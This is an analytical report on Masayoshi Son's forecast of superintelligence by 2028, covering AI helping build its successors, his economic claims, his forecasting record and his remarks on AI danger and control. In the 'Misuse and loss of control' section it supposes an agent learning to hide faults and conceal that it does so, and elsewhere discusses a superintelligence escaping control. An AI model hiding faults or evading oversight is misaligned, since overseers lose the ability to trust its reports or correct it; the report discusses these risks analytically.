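Son bases his 2028 forecast on AI models designing their successors. After talking to Sam Altman and OpenAI's engineers, he said he had learned that "a model is designing" a future model. He expects that human engineers will eventually be unable to keep up with the models they once built, and that each model will then generate the next, with results "exponentially smarter than all of us".

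OpenAI did not confirm the first step. Quartz reported that a spokesperson would not discuss unreleased models and pointed to what OpenAI had already disclosed. In February 2026 the company had called GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions to diagnose problems in the model's training, oversee its deployment and evaluate test results. These versions helped substantially with building the model but did not design it, since the engineers still chose what to build and decided when it was good enough.

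Other evidence from 2026 shows AI quickly taking on more of this work. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit share before early 2025. Writing code is only part of research, but in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but imprecision alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months.

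If the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time, and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI also speeds up the work that people lead, so the actual gain could be larger. The same formula gives a tenfold speed-up once AI leads 90% of the work, and a hundredfold one at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes when people have almost nothing left to do. This helps Son's argument, because modest gains today would not rule out a sudden jump later. It also means that the date depends on how long the hardest tasks take to automate, which he has not addressed.

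Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was further from that point in October 2026. It reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

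These statements conflict less than they seem to, because people use "recursive self-improvement" in two ways. Kavukcuoglu was referring to AI that helps to build its successors, which already happens. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own. According to Quartz, Anthropic said it had not built such a system but warned that one could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. An OpenAI research paper from June found "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. Son treated AI that helps to build its successors as if it could nearly do so on its own.

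His last step also assumes that each model will improve on the one before by enough to make the next improvement at least as large. If the gains shrink with each generation, progress slows even with no humans involved. New models also need chips, electricity and time for experiments, which a better design doesn't supply by itself. Son knows this, since he expects the world to spend trillions of dollars a year on these resources. The evidence makes 2028 more plausible than it looked when he first set a date for ASI, but it doesn't point to that year specifically.

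### The economic forecasts and the bubble

Son's cost estimates have grown as his predicted dates for artificial superintelligence (ASI) have come closer. In Riyadh in October 2024, he said ASI would take $9 trillion of cumulative investment and more than 200 million AI chips, according to TelecomTalk's *Expect Artificial Super Intelligence by 2035, Says SoftBank CEO*. (The Star printed $900 trillion, surely a mistake, since that is several years of world output.) By July 2026, he was estimating almost $5 trillion a year for data centres, chips, energy and other infrastructure, which would exceed his earlier total within two years.

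His estimate of the return has also risen. In 2024 he spoke of ASI replacing 5% of world GDP within ten years, producing annual profits of $4 trillion. In his June 2025 letter, *It all began with a photo* (SoftBank Group), he predicted that a few leading companies would generate value equal to at least 5% of world GDP in ten years, with profit margins of up to nearly 50%. In June 2026 he predicted that superintelligence would eventually add at least 10% to GDP. Three weeks later he said AI-related industries would replace about 20% of GDP in 2040 (Ono, 2026, *'Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward'*). He has not explained how these figures relate, though some describe replacing part of the economy and another describes adding to it.

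Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* that Son did not explain the $5 trillion either. Son argued that if AI revenue reached 20% of world GDP by 2040, spending ¥800 trillion a year would be "a rounding error". SoftBank's 2025 letter put 5% of future world GDP at about ¥1,300 trillion, so 20% would be about ¥5,200 trillion, and ¥800 trillion is about 15% of that, which is more than a rounding error. An industry could afford to reinvest 15% of its revenue, but Son assumed the 20% share, which is what investors doubt. Revenue also isn't comparable with GDP, because GDP leaves out what companies pay each other for supplies. AI companies could therefore have sales equal to 20% of GDP while contributing much less to it.

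Son has been dismissive of questions about whether AI is a bubble. At the June 2026 shareholder meeting, he called such talk "blasphemy against AI", according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). In July he called it "a foolish question". He argues the point more fully in his June letter, where he compares AI today with the early internet, which people also suspected was overvalued, and points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft went on to reshape whole industries.

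On 1 June 2026 Son told CNBC that the AI revolution was "probably 50x bigger than dot-com", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *SoftBank CEO says AI still a good stock-market bet for 2026*. That comparison doesn't settle whether AI is a bubble, because prices can be too high even for a technology that changes the world. Son was right about the internet, but SoftBank's shares still fell roughly 90% within a year of their February 2000 peak, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’* (2026).

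He also gains if investors believe him, because he owns about a third of SoftBank Group, which has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI. Constantin (2026) confirmed that total in October in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be*. Son wants the group's net assets to grow from ¥74 trillion in June 2026 to ¥1 quadrillion in 2042, which would require growth of nearly 18% a year for 16 years. His stake is also decent evidence that he means what he says, since he would lose heavily if AI disappointed, though he could still be wrong about the date.

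### How his earlier forecasts have done

Some of Son's 2017 forecasts were specific enough to check. He expected the number of transistors in a processor to pass the number of neurons in the brain, which he put at 30 billion, by 2018. Nvidia's leading AI chip had about 21 billion transistors that year and its successor had about 54 billion in 2020, so on his own figure he was roughly two years early. He also said that Arm would deliver about a trillion chips for the "internet of things" (everyday objects with network connections) over 20 years, according to Fortune (2017). By June 2025, Arm's partners had shipped a little over 325 billion chips of every kind in the company's history. The total had grown by about 25 billion a year since the end of 2023, half the average rate his forecast requires.

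Son's 2023 forecasts for 2030 have had mixed results. AI has already contributed to Nobel-winning science. The 2024 chemistry prize went partly to the creators of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A complete transition to self-driving vehicles by 2030 looks very unlikely, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade and most of those in use in 2030 will be ones people already own or are about to buy.

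The February 2025 forecast of AGI has two months left, and whether it comes true will depend on how AGI is defined. The claim that large Japanese corporations would get it first has already failed in practice. Crystal intelligence still had no named outside customer in August 2026, while companies elsewhere could buy OpenAI's models directly. In its June 2025 letter, SoftBank Group also promised one of the world's largest AI agents across the company by the end of that year, but SoftBank Corp. was still testing the technology in February 2026.

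Over a longer period, Son has been better at seeing which technologies would matter than at judging timing or price. CNN judged that his predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true but those about the internet of things had not. His early investment in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba paid off enormously, but he lost billions on the office-rental company WeWork. His Vision Fund then lost $27 billion and $32 billion in consecutive years, both records at the time (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*). Although Son already believed in AI, the fund had also sold its 4.9% stake in Nvidia in 2019, for a return of $3.3 billion. Quartz calculated that the stake would have been worth about $160 billion by June 2024.

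Son's optimism about AI has nevertheless served him better recently than caution has served most forecasters. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd himself, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. These results are a good reason not to dismiss Son's 2028 date just because it sounds extreme. However, Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and Son's forecasts are generally more aggressive than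 theirs in scale, though not always in timing.

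## Son's remarks on danger and control

When Son announced SB OAI Japan in February 2025, he also predicted that AGI would be able to understand human emotions, Axios reported. He had long been interested in this. SoftBank had once sold Pepper, a humanoid robot billed as "the world's first personal robot that can read emotions", but stopped making it in 2020, according to Newsio's *SoftBank founder Son makes his biggest bet* (2025). An AI system that reads emotions well could use the skill to comfort or manipulate people, so an AGI that understood emotions would not necessarily be kind.

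Son had mostly assumed that superintelligence would be kind. Bloomberg titled a clip from his 2017 interview with the investor David Rubenstein "Masayoshi Son Says Robots Won't Be the Death to Humanity", as listed in AdvisorAnalyst's *Softbank's Masayoshi Son (The David Rubenstein Show)* (2017). Quartz reported that he said at the June 2024 shareholder meeting that ASI would help with disease, wars and a meteor strike. According to Taylor, when Son first talked about goldfish, at the SoftBank World conference in October 2023, he meant people who resisted AI.

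### People as pets

Son met South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul on 5 December 2025 and extended his goldfish comparison to all people, likening ASI's future relationship with them to people's relationship with their pets. "We try to make them happy", RTÉ quoted him as saying. He added that ASI doesn't eat protein, so it would have no need to eat anyone. Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now". The two men also discussed the ethics of ASI, according to Financial News' *Masayoshi Son* (2025).

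The comparison is less comforting than Son intended. People look after their pets, but they also farm other animals and clear the habitats of many more, usually without any ill will. Even well-loved pets don't choose where they live. And although ASI wouldn't need protein, it would need land, chips and a lot of electricity, which people also want.

Son reportedly went further in the same meeting, saying people should stop thinking they could manage, teach or control AI. This account comes from MEXC's *Masayoshi Son warns that humans cannot manage or teach AI* (2025), which relied on Lee's policy adviser, Kim Yong-beom. iTiger's *South Korean President Meets SoftBank CEO to Discuss AI Collaboration* similarly reports that Son called for moving beyond attempts to control, educate or regulate AI. Neither outlet is a strong source, and both accounts may come from Kim's briefing, so the exact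 wording is uncertain. Ten months later, however, Son was asking countries to work together on control.

### "A crisis" in Japan's cybersecurity

Son's first prominent warning of 2026 was about criminals exploiting Japan's vulnerability to cyberattacks, which he called "a crisis" on 16 June at the Tokyo event where he presented Patching as a Service. He compared attackers' earlier methods to single rifle shots and their current ones to machine guns. ABC News reported that he repeatedly called the attackers "the bad guys" and said of the new service, "I feel it is our duty."

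Son was also selling a service whose intended customers included the companies that run Japan's airports and power systems, and an alarming speech was good marketing. The machine gun is still a fair image of what AI changes, because an attacker who once had to look for flaws by hand can now have software try thousands of systems at once.

Eight days later, in his annual letter to shareholders, Son called ASI itself "a tool, a colleague, and a partner" and insisted that it must work in harmony with human reason and morality. He wrote that humanity would become richer, freer and happier "if ASI is used in the right way". The letter explains how SoftBank will secure models, chips, data centres and robots, but does not describe a way to make ASI moral.

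### The Kyoto speech

On Sunday 4 October 2026, Son told an audience in Kyoto that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous". He added, "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human." According to Constantin, who drew on Bloomberg's report, Son said countries had to build trust to control the threat. IT之家's *软银集团孙正义罕见发出AI安全警告，呼吁各国携手应对威胁* (2026) reports that he saw the matter as urgent because AI's abilities were growing exponentially.

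Son was speaking at a side event of the Science and Technology in Society forum, a yearly international meeting. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, was beside him and had come to launch a declaration on using AI to speed up scientific research. Seventeen countries endorsed it. 卜 reported in *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险* that representatives of Japan, South Korea, Britain, Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined them on stage. The audience suited a plea about trust between countries, though the event was not about safety.

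The setting also makes Son's use of "super intelligence" ambiguous. The American government had just begun to use the term for all AI, and the declaration did the same. Some listeners may therefore have thought he was warning about the AI of 2026, though he has for years used the term to mean something far beyond it.

Bloomberg called it uncharacteristic of Son to say that AI could be super dangerous, and linked the remark to recent security breaches by AI models. Son had bet heavily on OpenAI and had spent years telling people that AI would make money and improve their lives. In July he told executives in Tokyo that "those who refuse to evolve are closing down their world" (Newsday, 2026).

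Bloomberg was right about the change in tone, but the content changed less. "Wrong hands" in October is much the same idea as "the bad guys" in June, extended from Japanese companies to the whole world. Son didn't become gloomier about AI in general. In the same speech he predicted that AI programs would start helping robots act in the physical world from 2027, and he repeated his forecast that AI would make up at least 20% of world GDP by 2040. Neither IT之家 nor 卜 mentions him proposing a treaty, inspections or limits on new models.

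### The Blackstone interview

Son gave a fuller account of his views on safety in an interview with the American investment firm Blackstone, released around the same time. Blackstone's *Insights* lists the interview in the series "Inside Blackstone", and nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), a summary dated 13 October, includes the video. It isn't clear whether he recorded it before or after Kyoto, so the interview isn't evidence that he changed his mind.

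The summary is also unreliable about who said what. It credits Son with the view that AI will transform society gradually, but in the much longer Chinese version, 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, that view comes from Blackstone's chairman, Stephen Schwarzman, who spoke after the interview.

The host, Christine Anderson, asked Son whether he agreed with OpenAI that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.) Son replied that he did not favour slowing down, because technological progress was the solution to such problems.

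Son compared AI to cars. As cars spread, societies made rules against drunk driving and required drivers to stop at red lights and keep to one side of the road. He said AI needs similar rules and manners, along with technology to defend against cyberattacks and stop bad AI agents from misbehaving. He also said people must teach agents what is wrong, so that they become good-hearted as well as capable. He wanted everyone to go ahead at full strength, with good intentions.

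### Misuse and loss of control

Son's remarks involve two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when a person directs an AI to do harm, as when a criminal has an agent break into a power company. Loss of control is when an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they can't correct or stop it. This can happen even if everyone involved means well. For example, an agent rewarded in training for reducing the number of reported faults might learn to hide faults, and a much more capable one might also hide that it was doing so.

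Son's cyberattack warning and the phrase "in the wrong hands" were both entirely about misuse. Keeping superintelligence in the right hands does not address the risk that no one can control it. His remark that humans no longer have the luxury of fighting each other is more ambiguous. Organiser's *Soft Bank's Masayoshi Son flags AI risks; Urges global cooperation* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that powerful models pose a "far greater threat". This could mean that AI itself is the common enemy, but misuse was the only danger he described directly.

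In the Blackstone interview, Son touched on loss of control when he discussed agents misbehaving, and his answer was to teach them better. That seems to conflict with what he reportedly told Lee. The best way to reconcile the two remarks is to assume he meant ASI in Seoul and today's agents in the interview. People might be able to teach an agent now but have no hope of controlling its successors. In that case, the teaching would have to succeed before ASI arrives, which Son expects in about 2028, and its effects would have to last.

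This will be harder if AI soon designs its own successors, as Son expects and presented as good news. Engineers who can't follow how a model was built will also struggle to tell whether it learned the right lessons.

### Whether control and speed fit together

Son wants countries to control superintelligence and companies to build it as fast as they can. If misuse is the main danger, these aims are compatible and can support each other. Criminals already have capable models and won't observe a pause. A bank or a power company with better AI can find its own flaws before an attacker does, which is the idea behind Patching as a Service. Countries can also negotiate while engineers work, and a country that slowed down alone might lose its influence over the rules.

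Son's forecast leaves only about two years to establish controls on superintelligence. More than a million Americans had died on the roads before Congress passed the first national vehicle safety law in 1966, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first atomic bomb. People could also learn from car crashes because each one was local and the survivors could change the law, but they might not have that chance if a superintelligence escaped control.

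Progress can also help with safety, because better models can test other models for flaws, but the tests may not improve as fast as the models. Anderson asked about this gap, and Son answered with an analogy. Elsewhere in the interview, Son said that nobody knows for certain what will happen in ten years. He took this as a reason to think bigger, but it is at least as good a reason to keep the option of stopping.

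Son's position is fairly convincing as a response to criminals but weak as a response to loss of control. He also has a great deal to lose from a slowdown, because investments made with borrowed money depend on OpenAI's growth. Investors and governments therefore shouldn't treat him as a neutral judge of how fast to go, though his financial interest doesn't make his argument wrong.

### How Altman differs

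Altman has been more willing to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November Altman argued for keeping humans in charge during a dispute over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026).

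Altman wants people to stay in control, and Son's remarks in Kyoto suggest that he does too, but they disagree about whether that could require slowing down. Altman's support for an industry-wide slowdown was a limited commitment, because it didn't require OpenAI to slow down alone. Still, he accepted the principle even though OpenAI would have to slow down with the rest of the industry, while Son, whose group is one of OpenAI's largest investors, rejected it.

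Their disagreement has little direct effect on OpenAI's plans, since SoftBank is a minority shareholder and can't set the pace. It could matter more when OpenAI next needs money, because a backer who dislikes delay may be less patient with a company that postpones a model for safety reasons.

### Who makes the safety decisions at SB OAI Japan

SB OAI Japan doesn't build frontier models, so it has no control over most of what Son and Altman disagree about, but it still has its own safety decisions to make. The owners have not published a contract that divides responsibility for safety, though their division of work implies roughly the following split.

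| Decision | OpenAI | SB OAI Japan and SoftBank Corp. |
|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | Trains it, tests it and sets what it refuses to do | Can give an agent stricter instructions |
| When to use a new model | Decides when to release it | Test it in the client's systems before relying on it |
| What data an agent can reach | Builds access controls into Frontier | Set the limits with the client |
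| What an agent may do alone | Supplies the tools for setting permissions | Agree with the client which actions need a person's approval |
| How to spot trouble | Can watch for abuse of its models | Keep logs and arrange for someone to read them |

The installers can't repair a model with bad aims, and OpenAI can't know which clients have given an agent their payroll password. The installers' one advantage is that strict permissions help against both dangers. Denying an agent permission to send money stops it from doing so, whether a thief has tricked it or it has gone wrong by itself.

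Patching as a Service needs particular care because it produces a ranked list of each client's weaknesses. If thousands of companies sign up, their combined lists will be a guide to attacking Japan's infrastructure, the sort of information Son fears could fall into the wrong hands. SoftBank Corp. and the venture have to decide who can read the lists, where to store them and when to delete them.

OpenAI's usage policies apply to businesses that build on its models, so they presumably bind the venture and its clients. OpenAI's profile of SB OAI Japan mentions no safety or AI ethics policy for the venture itself, and refers to safety only as something the venture improves in clients' systems by finding vulnerabilities. This work addresses outside attackers, but not what the venture's own agents might do.

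Human approval is the safeguard closest to what Altman means by keeping people in charge, but it takes time. If one engineer spent ten minutes checking the patch for each of the roughly 4,000 urgent flaws in SoftBank Corp.'s systems, the job would take about 670 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks. Attackers could use the unpatched flaws in the meantime, so a client would have good reason to let the AI install some patches without review. The venture and its clients will have to choose which patches to leave unchecked, and a mistake could shut down a client's system.
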